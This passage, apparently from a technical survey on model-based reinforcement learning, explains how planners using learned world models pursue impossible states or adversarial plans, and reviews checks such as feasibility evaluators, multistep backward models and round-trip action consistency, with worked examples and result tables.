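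A strict match function avoids this in a grid, but in a continuous space, where exact matches almost never occur, it would teach the evaluator to reject every target. Zhao discusses two alternatives. One is to compare partial descriptions, as the original Skipper does with its binary values, but in a large environment each description can stand for a huge number of states. The other is to accept any state within a certain distance of the target.

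Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this, because the numbers in a latent state have different scales. Suppose one component typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1. A difference of 1 is negligible in the first and enormous in the second, but ordinary distance treats them alike. When they adapted the evaluator to Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined latent states, Zhao and colleagues used the *Mahalanobis distance* instead. If the components vary independently, it amounts to dividing each difference by the typical variation of that component:

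distance² = (difference₁ / variation₁)² + (difference₂ / variation₂)² + …

In the example, a difference of 1 then contributes 0.1² = 0.01 for the first component and 10² = 100 for the second. The full version also accounts for which components tend to vary together.

A further check requires the agent to predict similar values, rewards and discounts for the two states. This could catch the false arrival at the wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cell beside the wall is worth 0.9¹¹, or 0.31, while a cell three moves from the exit would be worth 0.9², or 0.81. But the value network has never been trained on the wall cell either. If it gives both cells a similar value, the check will accept the match.

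Each of these comparisons needs its own threshold, and it is hard to tell whether a threshold is right. On Atari games, where nobody can compute the true distances, Zhao and colleagues compared the estimated distance between two states in a trajectory with the number of steps between them, and the two roughly matched. This supports the estimates for states that follow one another in the game, but it does not test whether the evaluator would reject a state that the game cannot produce.

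Some planners have no match function. They propose a target and then maximise some signal without checking whether the agent has reached it, so the evaluator has nothing to learn from. Zhao leaves these agents to future work. A less serious problem is that some agents can recognise a target but cannot turn an arbitrary state into one. *Episode* and *pertask* need that conversion, but *generate* does not, because the generator's output is already a target. An evaluator used only to reject targets can therefore train on *generate* alone.

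### Places the agent has not yet visited

In his thesis, Zhao says the main limitation of this work is that its experiments focused on grids. The grids were also more favourable than many environments because training episodes could start in any non-terminal state, so the agent soon had experience from all over each layout. Most robots start each attempt in much the same place, and their early experience covers only a small area around it.

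As with delusion suppression, the learning rule treats a real place that the agent has never reached like an impossible one. Once the planner rejects such a place, the agent is less likely to go there, so it may never record the arrival that would correct the estimate. A designer could prevent this by letting the agent pursue some rejected targets during training, though a few of those attempts would be wasted or dangerous.

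## Impossible states in value learning

Impossible states can also harm an agent that plans only in the background and never pursues a subgoal, because they distort the values it later uses to choose actions.

Dyna usually learns *action values*. An action value is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each transition, real or simulated, the agent applies the same rule, known as Q-learning:

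new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of next state − old estimate)

The value of the next state is the highest of its action values, and α is the learning rate. Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the agent already has correct estimates for every real cell in the small grid. The cell just left of the wall in the top row is worth 0.31. Moving right from there wastes a step against the wall, which makes that action worth 0.28. But the model predicts that the move leads into the wall cell, whose value is still at its starting level of 1. One simulated update changes the estimate for moving right to

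0.28 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.28) = 0.59

Moving down is worth only 0.31, so the agent now prefers to push against the wall.

The error then spreads one cell further left, where moving right is also worth 0.28. The next update there raises this value to 0.28 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.59 − 0.28), or 0.41. The agent can really make this second transition, so checking it would not reveal the error.

Real experience corrects the error slowly. When the agent pushes against the wall, it stays where it is, and the update lowers the estimate by 5%. If one simulated update follows each real one, the estimate ends up alternating between 0.81 and 0.86.

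The wall cell's value is arbitrary because the agent never visits the cell and so never corrects it. The value depends on the starting values and on how the network generalises. A low value does harm too, since the agent may avoid a good action and never collect the experience that would correct the model.

### Four designs for Dyna

*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) proposed the *Hallucinated Value Hypothesis*, which is that an agent learns a worse policy if it updates the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. That paper and the longer version of the study, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024), tested the hypothesis by comparing four designs for Dyna.

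The designs differ in the direction of the model and the length of the update. A forward model predicts the next state, whereas a backward model (or *predecessor model*) takes a state and an action and predicts the previous state. A one-step update uses the value of the next state. A multi-step update adds up the rewards over several steps and uses the value of the state at the end.

| Model | Update | Value that changes | Value it moves towards |
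|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | One-step | Each state on the path | The simulated state after it |
| Forward | Multi-step | The real state at the start | The newest simulated state |
| Backward | One-step | Each simulated state on the path | The state after it, real or simulated |
| Backward | Multi-step | Each simulated state on the path | The real state at the end |

Suppose a backward model starts from the cell left of the wall and wrongly predicts that the agent came from the wall cell by moving left. Either kind of update then changes the value of the wall cell, which does little harm because the agent is never there. If the model next predicts that the agent entered the wall cell from the left, the simulated path starts and ends in the same real cell and passes through the wall cell.

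A one-step update moves the real cell's value towards the wall cell's, which repeats the original problem. A multi-step update skips the wall cell and uses the value of the real cell at the end of the path, two steps later. The target is 0.9² × 0.31, or about 0.25, close to the correct 0.28. The path is still impossible, but the target comes from a state whose value the agent has learned.

This only works if the update grows with the path. An update that always covered two steps would not reach the real state at the end of a three-step path. Stopping the backward model after one prediction also avoids the problem, but values then spread more slowly.

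When a neural network estimates values, changing the value of an impossible state can also change the values of real states. Aminmansour and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because a large enough network can fit the impossible state separately, and targets based on real values should mostly agree with what the network has already learned.

### Tests of the hypothesis

The first test used BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a border that the agent cannot enter. The researchers gave the agent a model that was accurate except that it predicted moves into the border, and they set all starting values to 1. The three designs that update towards simulated states improved at first but soon stopped improving. After 100,000 steps, they gave high values to the real cells along the border, and their agents kept heading there instead of towards the goal in the centre. The multi-step backward design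 and the backward model that stops after one prediction both avoided this problem and learned faster than Q-learning without a model.

With one-step updates, the false values in the border fell over time because the model also simulated moves from the border back to real cells. Such an agent might eventually recover, but only after behaving badly for a long time.

BorderWorld shows that the mechanism works, but the researchers built it to produce the failure, so they also trained neural networks as models for three standard tasks: balancing a pole (Cartpole), crossing a field with puddles (Puddleworld) and catching falling objects (Catcher). The models learned from 100,000 recorded transitions. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three designs that update towards simulated states did worse than Q-learning without planning. The multi-step backward design did best.

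Two results fit the false-value explanation less well. In Cartpole, every design except the multi-step forward one beat Q-learning. In Puddleworld, the backward model that stops after one prediction did worse than Q-learning although it never updates towards a simulated state, so avoiding false values is evidently not enough. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that this model spread values too slowly.

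Letting the model keep learning did not remove the problem. With retraining every 32 steps, the multi-step backward design still did best in Catcher and Puddleworld, while the designs performed more similarly in Cartpole.

These three tasks support the hypothesis about simulated states in general, but they are weaker evidence about impossible ones. A model that predicts a real but wrong next state also gives the agent a wrong value, and only BorderWorld separates this error from the prediction of impossible states.

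Backward models also have their own difficulty, because several states can lead to the same one. This happens even in the small grid, where the next state is fully predictable. If the agent has just tried to move right and is now beside the wall, it may have come from the cell to the left, or it may have already been beside the wall and bumped into it.

### Cancelling an update

Zhao and colleagues keep the usual forward model and add their feasibility evaluator to Dyna. Each simulated next state is a target one step away, so only the first bar of the evaluator's histogram matters. If the evaluator estimates less than a 5% chance that the agent can reach the state in one step, they set the error in the update to zero. In the small grid, the estimate for pushing against the wall would stay at 0.28.

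Rejection is less disruptive in Dyna than in Skipper or LEAP because it requires no replacement. The agent learns nothing from the rejected simulated transition. Even if the evaluator rejects a whole batch, the agent still learns from its real experience.

The rule has two weaknesses. The definition of feasibility leaves the choice of action to the policy, so a check based on it alone would miss incorrect action outcomes. The threshold can also remove rare events. If an action has a 2% chance of dropping the agent into lava, a good evaluator would reject the simulated transitions that show this, and the action would look safer than it is.

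Zhao and colleagues tested rejection in both of their grids, SwordShieldMonster and RandDistShift, using the standard mixture of training targets. Rejection significantly improved Dyna's performance in both. In SwordShieldMonster, the share of rejected updates levelled off as the model and the evaluator learned.

Both results come from the 50 training layouts, whereas the tests of Skipper and LEAP used new ones. The results show that rejection helps an agent learn, but not that it also helps on unfamiliar layouts. Zhao and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary Dyna, so it is also unclear whether rejection works better than a multi-step backward model.

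### Longer imagined paths

Dreamer imagines paths of many steps and trains a policy and a value network (the *critic*) on them. The target for each state on a path is its *λ-return*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

return = reward + γ × ((1 − λ) × critic's value of next state + λ × return of next state)

At the end of the path, the return equals the critic's value. The return depends mostly on the critic when λ is near 0 and mostly on the imagined future when λ is near 1.

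Suppose a path runs from a real state A through B and X to C, with no rewards on the way, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The critic values B and C at 0.3 and X, which is impossible, at 1. The return used as the critic's target is then 0.57 for B and 0.39 for A. If X were also valued at 0.3, the targets would be only 0.26 for B and 0.25 for A.

Zhao and colleagues adapted their evaluator to DreamerV2 (2021). The evaluator needs a match function, which Dreamer lacks. Part of Dreamer's latent state is random and almost never repeats, so they compare only the deterministic part. As described earlier, they use the Mahalanobis distance and also require similar predictions of value, reward and discount.

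They apply this distance to pairs of successive states, comparing the current state and the real next state with the same current state and the imagined next state. In effect, this measures the difference between the two next states relative to how much the next state usually varies given the current one. A difference can therefore count as a mismatch even if it is small compared with the variation over a whole game.

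Three rules then decide which imagined states the agent uses:

1. If a state is unlikely to follow from the one before it, its value does not count in that update. Later states can still count.
2. If the agent cannot reach a state from the real starting state in any number of steps, its value does not count either. This catches errors that build up along the path.
3. If a state is entirely unreachable, the agent does not update that state's own value.

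The first two rules shorten the returns. In the example, B comes just before the rejected state X and has no trustworthy target, so the agent does not update B's value. The return for A stops at B and becomes 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. States after X keep their original returns.

In preliminary Atari runs of 100,000 interactions, this adaptation brought negligible gains. Zhao and colleagues think that Dreamer's latent states take so long to settle that the evaluator had little time to adapt. They expected a difference in longer runs but lacked the computing power for them. Zhao's thesis gives the same explanation. Nobody seems to have done the longer runs since, so the case for using rejection in Dreamer rests on results from small grids.

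### Trusting the critic instead

Two studies from autumn 2026 also shorten imagined returns, mainly in DreamerV3, but do so differently. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates how much evidence it has for each transition. Doubt is 2 / (2 + evidence), so two units of evidence give a doubt of 50%, and 198 units give 1%. Training lowers the evidence estimates everywhere, and only data from transitions the agent has experienced counteracts this. The more doubtful a step is, the more the return relies on the critic rather than the imagined future.

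*Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026) uses a signal based on how an auxiliary network expands or contracts the latent space along the path. When the signal falls below a threshold, the method ends the return and uses the critic's value at that point. Gupta and Lee report faster learning and better late performance on continuous-control tasks and the Atari game Pong. They don't claim that a low signal identifies a wrong prediction.

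Both methods protect the agent from prediction errors after the doubtful state, but they keep the critic's value of that state, which may be false. If the return stops at X, the target for B becomes 0.9 × 1, or 0.90, and the target for A becomes 0.54. Both are worse than the uncorrected targets of 0.57 and 0.39.

Wen and colleagues prove a limit on the error in their returns, but the proof assumes that the critic is correct, and an impossible state has no correct value. The problem may be milder in practice than in my example, because Dreamer also trains its critic on imagined states, which can bring an extreme value closer to the others.

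When the agent compares possible courses of action, Wen and colleagues give rewards less weight as trust falls, and a course that has lost all trust gains nothing from the critic's value at its end. This is closer to rejecting the course than to falling back on the critic. In one maze run, an agent that turned back when its doubt stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this result comes from choosing actions rather than learning values.

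### Planning over a few given subgoals

An agent can also do its background planning without generating any states. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a short list of subgoals, such as the four doorways and the goal in a building with four rooms. Given a state and a nearby subgoal, the model outputs only the discounted reward along the way and the discounted probability of arriving. The agent then runs value iteration over the subgoals, as Skipper does over its checkpoints, using that discounted probability as the discount.

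In the small grid, the list could contain just the door and the exit. The discounted probability of reaching the door from the start is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Multiplying it by the door's value of 0.53 gives the start its correct value of 0.25. The wall cell never enters the calculation because it is not on the list.

Lo and colleagues use these values to compute a bonus for each reward, rather than as direct targets. The bonus is γ times the subgoal-based value of the new state minus that of the old one. Along a whole path, the bonuses cancel out except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they do not change which policy is best. In principle, a wrong subgoal value therefore slows learning without changing what the agent should finally learn, whereas Dyna's updates can keep pulling the estimates towards a false value.

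The bonuses made agents learn significantly faster in the four rooms and in PinBall, a game of steering a ball around obstacles. But with a neural network in PinBall, the agent at first settled on a poor policy because some bonuses were ten times larger than the rewards. Multiplying the bonuses by 0.1 or limiting them to between −1 and 1 solved this.

Lo and colleagues found that very poorly chosen subgoals can make learning worse in goal-space planning. They assume that someone supplies the subgoals, but acknowledge that a larger set might require a network to generate them. Such a network could propose impossible subgoals again, so Zhao and colleagues include goal-space planning among the methods that could use their evaluator.

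## How search selects the model's errors, and how plans can be checked

A planner that searches directly over actions, as CEM does, needs no generator and no list of subgoals. It can still aim for states that the agent will not reach, because the search favours plans whose outcomes the world model gets wrong.

The planner ranks plans by predicted cost, usually the distance from the last predicted state to the goal. This equals the true cost plus the model's error, so a plan can score well because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose a planner compares five plans:

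| Plan | True cost | Model's error | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| C | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 3.0 | −2.1 | 0.9 |
| E | 2.5 | +1.5 | 4.0 |

The errors average zero, yet the planner picks D, the worst of the five. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, shows that even an unbiased model overrates the plan it selects, on average. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. The loss depends on the errors for only two plans, the best one and the chosen one. Here the planner loses 2.0 by choosing D over A, and the errors for D and A differ by 2.3.

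If the errors are large, searching more plans makes the overrating worse. Suppose all plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans then looks about 1.5 better than it is, and the best-looking of 9,000 about 3.8 better. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, consider a fixed set of *N* plans with unbiased errors that do not depend on the plans' true quality. They show that the chosen plan is on average at most 2σ√(2 ln *N*) worse than the best one, where σ measures the size of the errors. Search is therefore fairly safe if σ is small compared with the differences between good and bad plans.

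In each round, CEM samples new plans around those with the lowest predicted cost, so if the model underestimates costs in some region, the next samples come from that region. *LeWorldModel* describes CEM as returning the mean of its final sampling distribution instead of the single best sample. Averaging cancels errors that vary from plan to plan, but not an error that the whole region shares.

### A plan's predicted states are its subgoals

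The world model predicts a state after each step of a plan, and these states are the plan's intermediate targets. Suppose the plan in the small grid is five moves right along the top row, and the model predicts that the third move takes the agent across the wall, from the third column to the fifth. In the model's prediction, the agent then reaches the exit on its fifth move.

Every predicted state in this plan is a real cell, and the agent could get from the third column to the fifth in ten moves through the door, so none of the states is a hallucinated target. But feasibility depends on the policy, which here is the list of planned actions. An agent that follows this list pushes against the wall three times and reaches none of the cells beyond it. Checking the predicted states one by one would not reveal this failure.

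### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. The title refers to images optimised to fool a classifier. In their example, the classifier labels a mosaic of coloured blocks a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. By analogy, they call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

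Most benchmarks let the agent replan during an episode, which hides how often a single search goes wrong. Tian and colleagues instead ran one search per problem and executed the current plan in the simulator after every CEM iteration, always from the same starting state. They could then compare each plan's predicted cost with its true cost, computed from the simulator's final image.

Their clearest case is Wall, a task in which the agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The world model was DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained network extracts from images. Success over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose from the eleventh iteration on. Success fell much less with LeWorldModel, from 68% to 64% in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from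 80% to 77% in TwoRoom, another two-room task.

The *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that the final plan fails, out of those solved by the plan from at least one iteration. On Wall, 122 problems were solved at some iteration, and the final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. This measure is somewhat harsh because, with 30 chances per problem, a plan that hovers around the threshold for success will probably succeed at least once, and the problem then counts toward the rate if the final plan happens to miss the threshold. The rising true cost is better evidence that the search moved away from good plans.

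Tian and colleagues computed the rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Besides CEM, they tested MPPI, which also samples many plans but averages them, giving more weight to plans with lower predicted costs. The rates ranged from 0% to 68%, with seven combinations at 14% or more and the other six at 8% or less. Adversarial plans are common with some released models and rare with others.

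One remedy is to keep every action within the range of the training data. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success to 52%. On Cube, where only 3% of actions had been out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The planner there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, a problem that limits on individual actions cannot prevent.

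### Predictions that look normal

Another possible check is to reject plans whose predicted states look unlike the training data. On problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration, Tian and colleagues tested whether such novelty scores could separate later plans that failed from those that still worked. In this test, an AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
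| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of last predicted state to nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions out of range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores fail because the planner has already pushed the prediction towards the goal. The goal is a real state, so a prediction close to it looks real even if the actions don't lead there. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the last predicted state was as close to the training data as a real image is.

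### Puzzles in which plausibility helps

Plausibility scores have worked well in a different kind of planner. LatPlan, a system from 2018, learns the rules of a puzzle from pairs of images taken before and after a move. It represents each state as a list of yes-or-no values and gives the learned rules to a standard planning program. These rules can allow far too many moves. A real sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles has at most four possible moves at a time, but one learned version allowed up to about 125. One of its plans included an image with two zeros and a digit that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6.

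*Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (Takata and Fukunaga, 2023) changes the search and leaves the learned model as it is. The search decodes each state into an image, counts how many pixels fall into each of ten brightness ranges, and compares the counts with those of the goal image. Sliding a tile only moves pixels, so the counts should stay the same. The search looks first at states whose counts match best.

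| Puzzle (20 problems each) | Valid plans, ordinary search | Valid plans, plausibility search |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tiles with handwritten digits | 0 to 9 | 20 |
| Towers of Hanoi, four discs | 0 to 2 | 15 to 20 |
| Fifteen tiles with a picture | 14 or 15 | 20 |

The gain depends on how flawed the model is. With the best of 60 training settings, ordinary search already found valid plans for all 20 eight-tile problems. But choosing those settings requires someone who can tell valid plans from invalid ones, and that person may not be available. The method was also slow, averaging 8.3 hours per problem on the fifteen-tile puzzle. It does not suit puzzles like LightsOut, where every move changes the amount of black and white.

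Checking plausibility helps LatPlan because many of its errors are targets that can never be reached and that look wrong once decoded. The check also uses the puzzle's constant pixel counts, which the ordinary search does not enforce. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the predicted states look normal, and the error is in how the model connects actions to states.

How the agent uses the plan also matters. LatPlan outputs a sequence of pictures, and a person or robot then moves the tiles to match each picture in turn. A CEM planner outputs actions, so correct pictures are useless if the actions do not produce them.

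Even in LatPlan, the pixel counts can't be used to tell whether one state can follow another. Swapping two tiles in a picture leaves the counts unchanged, but no sequence of legal moves can swap two tiles and leave everything else in place. For this reason, half of all arrangements of a sliding-tile puzzle can't be reached from any given starting arrangement. The plans were still valid, so the learned rules probably contained few such jumps between real states. Takata and Fukunaga suggest judging whole paths as a next step.

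### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues use a plan's actions to check its connections. They trained a small inverse-dynamics model on real transitions, and they use it to infer actions from the plan's predicted states and compare them with the planned actions. They call this the *round-trip check* because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions.

Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and the states before and after a block do not determine the five actions in it. Suppose each action moves an agent along a line by the action's value. The blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, −1, 2, 0, 1) both move it five units, so they connect the same two states, and only the sum of the actions can be recovered from those states. A network that has to predict the individual actions can do no better than the average of the blocks with that sum, here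 (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The squared difference between this average and the second block is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 10, so a planner that used it as a penalty would penalize a plan that works.

Measurements on TwoRoom confirm this. A network scored 0.96 for the sum of a block of actions and −0.04 for the individual actions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the mean. A network more than twenty times larger, trained three times as long, improved the score for individual actions by at most 0.02.

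The check therefore compares sums. For a plan with *H* blocks, the mismatch is

*r* = (1/*H*) × the sum over all blocks of |*g*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁) − *s*(*a*ₜ)|²

Here *z*ₜ and *z*ₜ₊₁ are the predicted states before and after block *t*, *g* is the inverse-dynamics model, and *s*(*a*ₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in that block. If the planned actions add up to 8 but the predicted states are 5 units apart, the block contributes (5 − 8)² = 9.

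The planner then minimises

predicted cost + β × (spread of predicted costs / spread of mismatches) × *r*

The spreads are standard deviations over the plans in the current round, and dividing one by the other puts the two terms on the same scale. β is the only setting to choose, and Tian and colleagues picked it from four values using about 50 separate problems per task.

### When the check can work

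The check does not have to recognise every adversarial plan. It only has to change the ranking. Suppose the model gives an adversarial plan a cost of 0.1 and a good plan a cost of 0.3, and their mismatches are 0.9 and 0.2. If λ is the total weight on the mismatch, the planner prefers the good plan when

λ × (0.9 − 0.2) > 0.3 − 0.1

which means any λ above about 0.29. In general, the adversarial plan must have the larger mismatch, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference. If both plans match their predictions equally well, no weight will help.

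This condition does not rule out every error. In the grid example, the model predicted a two-column jump from a single move, which the check would detect. But a model could also predict that the agent passes through the wall at its normal speed. The predicted movement would agree with the actions, so the mismatch would probably be small.

Alrasheed and colleagues found that an inverse-dynamics model detected prediction errors no better than chance, because even wrong predictions usually looked like the result of the chosen action. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding, because Alrasheed and colleagues tried to separate large errors from small ones, whereas Tian and colleagues tried to steer a search that selects for errors. The optimised plans on Wall contained blocks whose sums were too large for the movement in their predicted states.

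### Results of the check

The table covers all 13 combinations. Each success rate is for a single plan without replanning.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
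| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

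Success rose in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, and the gain was significant in five. None of the other six combinations showed a significant gain, and success fell in five of them. When there are few adversarial plans to avoid, the penalty can only interfere with plans that would have worked. A designer should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check. Measuring it requires a simulator or many real trials.

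Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to reach a position, has a high adversarial rate but gained only four percentage points. Its actions are torques, and the effect of a torque depends on when it acts and how the arm is already moving, so the sum of the actions in a block is less informative about where the arm ends up.

On Wall, the check lowered CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. With the check, CEM succeeded 76% of the time after 30 iterations, compared with 56% when stopped at its best iteration without the check. After 60 iterations, success with the check fell to 65%, which suggests that CEM eventually finds plans that pass the check but still fail.

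The check has fewer errors to correct when the system replans. In Cube, it still raised success from 70% to 81%. On Wall, it made almost no difference after two plans (89% against 88%), partly because the standard procedure stops each search after ten iterations, just before the plans begin to deteriorate. The first plan on Wall succeeded in 66% of problems with the check and 54% without it. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

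### The mislabelled data behind the worst case

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the released training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. DINO-WM learned both, so it predicted positions that changed half as much as they should. CEM therefore chose actions that were too large. Nothing looked wrong during training, because the model's error on held-out data from the same source was normal.

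Training the model further with corrected positions raised CEM's success from 39% to 82% and lowered its adversarial rate to 5%. The same extra training with the wrong positions reached only 42% on a smaller set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the corrected labels. The check reached 76% without correction, and the difference from 82% could be due to chance.

On Wall, search turned a fault that ordinary testing missed into a failure on most problems, which is a good reason to test planners as well as predictions. But with correct labels, DINO-WM would have been among the models that hardly need the check, so the 52% rate is not typical of a sound model. The fault also suits the check unusually well, because the fault separates the size of the actions from the size of the predicted movement. Cube is better evidence that the check works more widely, since Tian and colleagues report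 no such fault there and nearly all the planned actions were within the normal range.

### Other penalties

The round-trip check builds on *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which also infers an action from each predicted transition and adds its difference from the planned action to the cost. The paper reports better planning with four world models on six tasks, and the same accuracy as an ordinary planner with much less computation. ACID compares actions individually, while the round-trip check compares their sum, so the two differ only when the model predicts one state for a sequence of several actions. Tian and colleagues found that the sum worked better in that case. On Wall without replanning, the per-action comparison reached 64%, against 76% for the sum. With replanning, the per-action comparison reached 76%, which was worse than CEM alone at 88%. They used ACID's target with their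 own network, so they did not test the complete method.

*Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to models that generate actions and future states together. Choosing among plans by how well the actions and states agree raised success in two sets of simulated robot tasks without further training.

An older approach penalises unfamiliar plans. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. They added noise to short stretches of past states and actions and trained a network to remove it. The penalty on a planned stretch is the size of the network's correction, which is larger for unfamiliar stretches.

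In Half-cheetah, a simulated running task, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, though returns varied by about 3,000. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. In Cartpole, where the planner found no errors to exploit, the penalty made no clear difference. The penalty also discouraged exploration, and agents trained with it learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes. It can detect unusual combinations of states and actions, unlike a novelty score for predicted states alone, but it also penalises good plans that are new.

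Disagreement between models is another common warning signal. A designer trains several copies of the world model from different random starting points and penalises plans for which their predictions differ. With five predictors, Tian and colleagues reached 61% on Wall, better than CEM alone but well below the check. If all copies learn from the same wrong positions, they will make the same wrong prediction, so disagreement is poorly suited to detecting this fault.

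Disagreement between the copies may also be least informative where a planner needs it most. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) also cites the problem that long rollouts in recurrent world models can drift towards situations common in the training data, where the copies agree even though the prediction is wrong.

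*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) adds a second check on the end of a plan. Its planner, also called LEAP but unrelated to the 2019 agent, uses LeWorldModel plus a decoder that turns the last two predicted states into a numerical description, such as an object's position. A plan scores well only if its final latent state and this description both match the goal.

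Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% with CEM to 94.8% with Pham and Bera's full planner. Most of the gain came from parts of the planner other than the decoder. In a separate comparison with 50 trials per task, CEM reached 77.0%, while Pham and Bera's planner reached 91.0% without the decoder and 96.5% with it. Even without the decoder, the planner starts from actions suggested by a network trained on demonstrations, improves them with gradients, and limits them to the allowed range.

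The decoder can show that a latent state close to the goal represents the wrong position, but it uses the same prediction as the rest of the planner. If the model wrongly predicts that the plan reaches the goal exactly, both the latent and decoded scores will be good, so the decoder cannot replace a check on the actions. The decoder check also requires a numerical goal position, which a robot with only a camera image may not have.

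### Failures that a better search can fix

Planning can also fail because the search misses a good plan that the model would have rated highly. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, kept three world models fixed and changed only how CEM samples. Ordinary CEM draws the five actions of a block independently, so they partly cancel and only a fifth of the variation goes into the block's average. Their version draws one action per block and repeats it five times.

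Changing the planner cut failures from 135 to 61, with 1,188 episodes per planner, so at least 74 of the original failures (about 55%) were avoidable without a better model. Yin and colleagues count both missed plans and overrated plans as search errors, so we can't infer from this figure how many failures were adversarial.

One of their experiments does show overrating directly. They gave the same repeated actions to a planner that executes its single best-scoring plan instead of an average. In PushT, its success fell from 52 to 34 of 96 episodes. They examined 24 of these episodes more closely and found that 35% of the planned block movements were outside the training range, and the typical true cost was four times the predicted cost. With CEM, which executes an average, less than 1% of the movements were outside the range, and the true and predicted costs were almost equal.

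Jia and colleagues separate the two causes of failure by scoring a plan known to work with the planner's cost function. If this plan has a lower predicted cost than everything CEM tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the model ranked a bad plan at least as high as a good one. Missed plans accounted for 29 of 34 failures in PushT with DINO-WM, and none of 67 in Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks.

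In Metaworld, the distance to the goal was a good measure of success when computed from the real final images, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC was only 0.54 when the distance was computed from the predicted images. Within a single task, the distance ranked a successful plan above a failed one 98% of the time with real images and 25% of the time with predicted images, which is worse than chance.

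In PushT, a search four times as large raised success with DINO-WM from 62 to 70 of 96 episodes. In Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but success went from 45 to 43.

Jia and colleagues also classify 19 of 25 failures on Wall as missed plans. This description and Tian and colleagues' can apply to the same failure, though they seem contradictory. CEM may settle on a plan that wrongly appears to reach the goal even though a good plan it never tried has a lower predicted cost. The check can then help by making CEM less likely to choose the bad plan, and a search that finds the good plan can also help.

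When the model's ranking is unreliable, it may be better not to use it. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues took the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the start and goal positions of the robot's hand. Letting the world model choose among them solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging them solved 127. Without the hand's goal position, averaging solved only 13.

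## Proposing only subgoals that can be reached

Feasibility evaluators and plan checks act on targets the model has already produced. A designer can also restrict what the planner may propose, so that it proposes fewer unreachable targets.

### Remembered states and compressed goals

The simplest restriction is to propose only states that the agent has already been in. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) does this using the replay buffer, the store of past experience that an agent trains on. The agent treats stored observations as points on a map and connects two of them if a learned estimate puts them close together. It then finds the shortest path to the goal and follows it from one observation to the next. It could reach goals more than 100 steps away in tasks with camera images as input.

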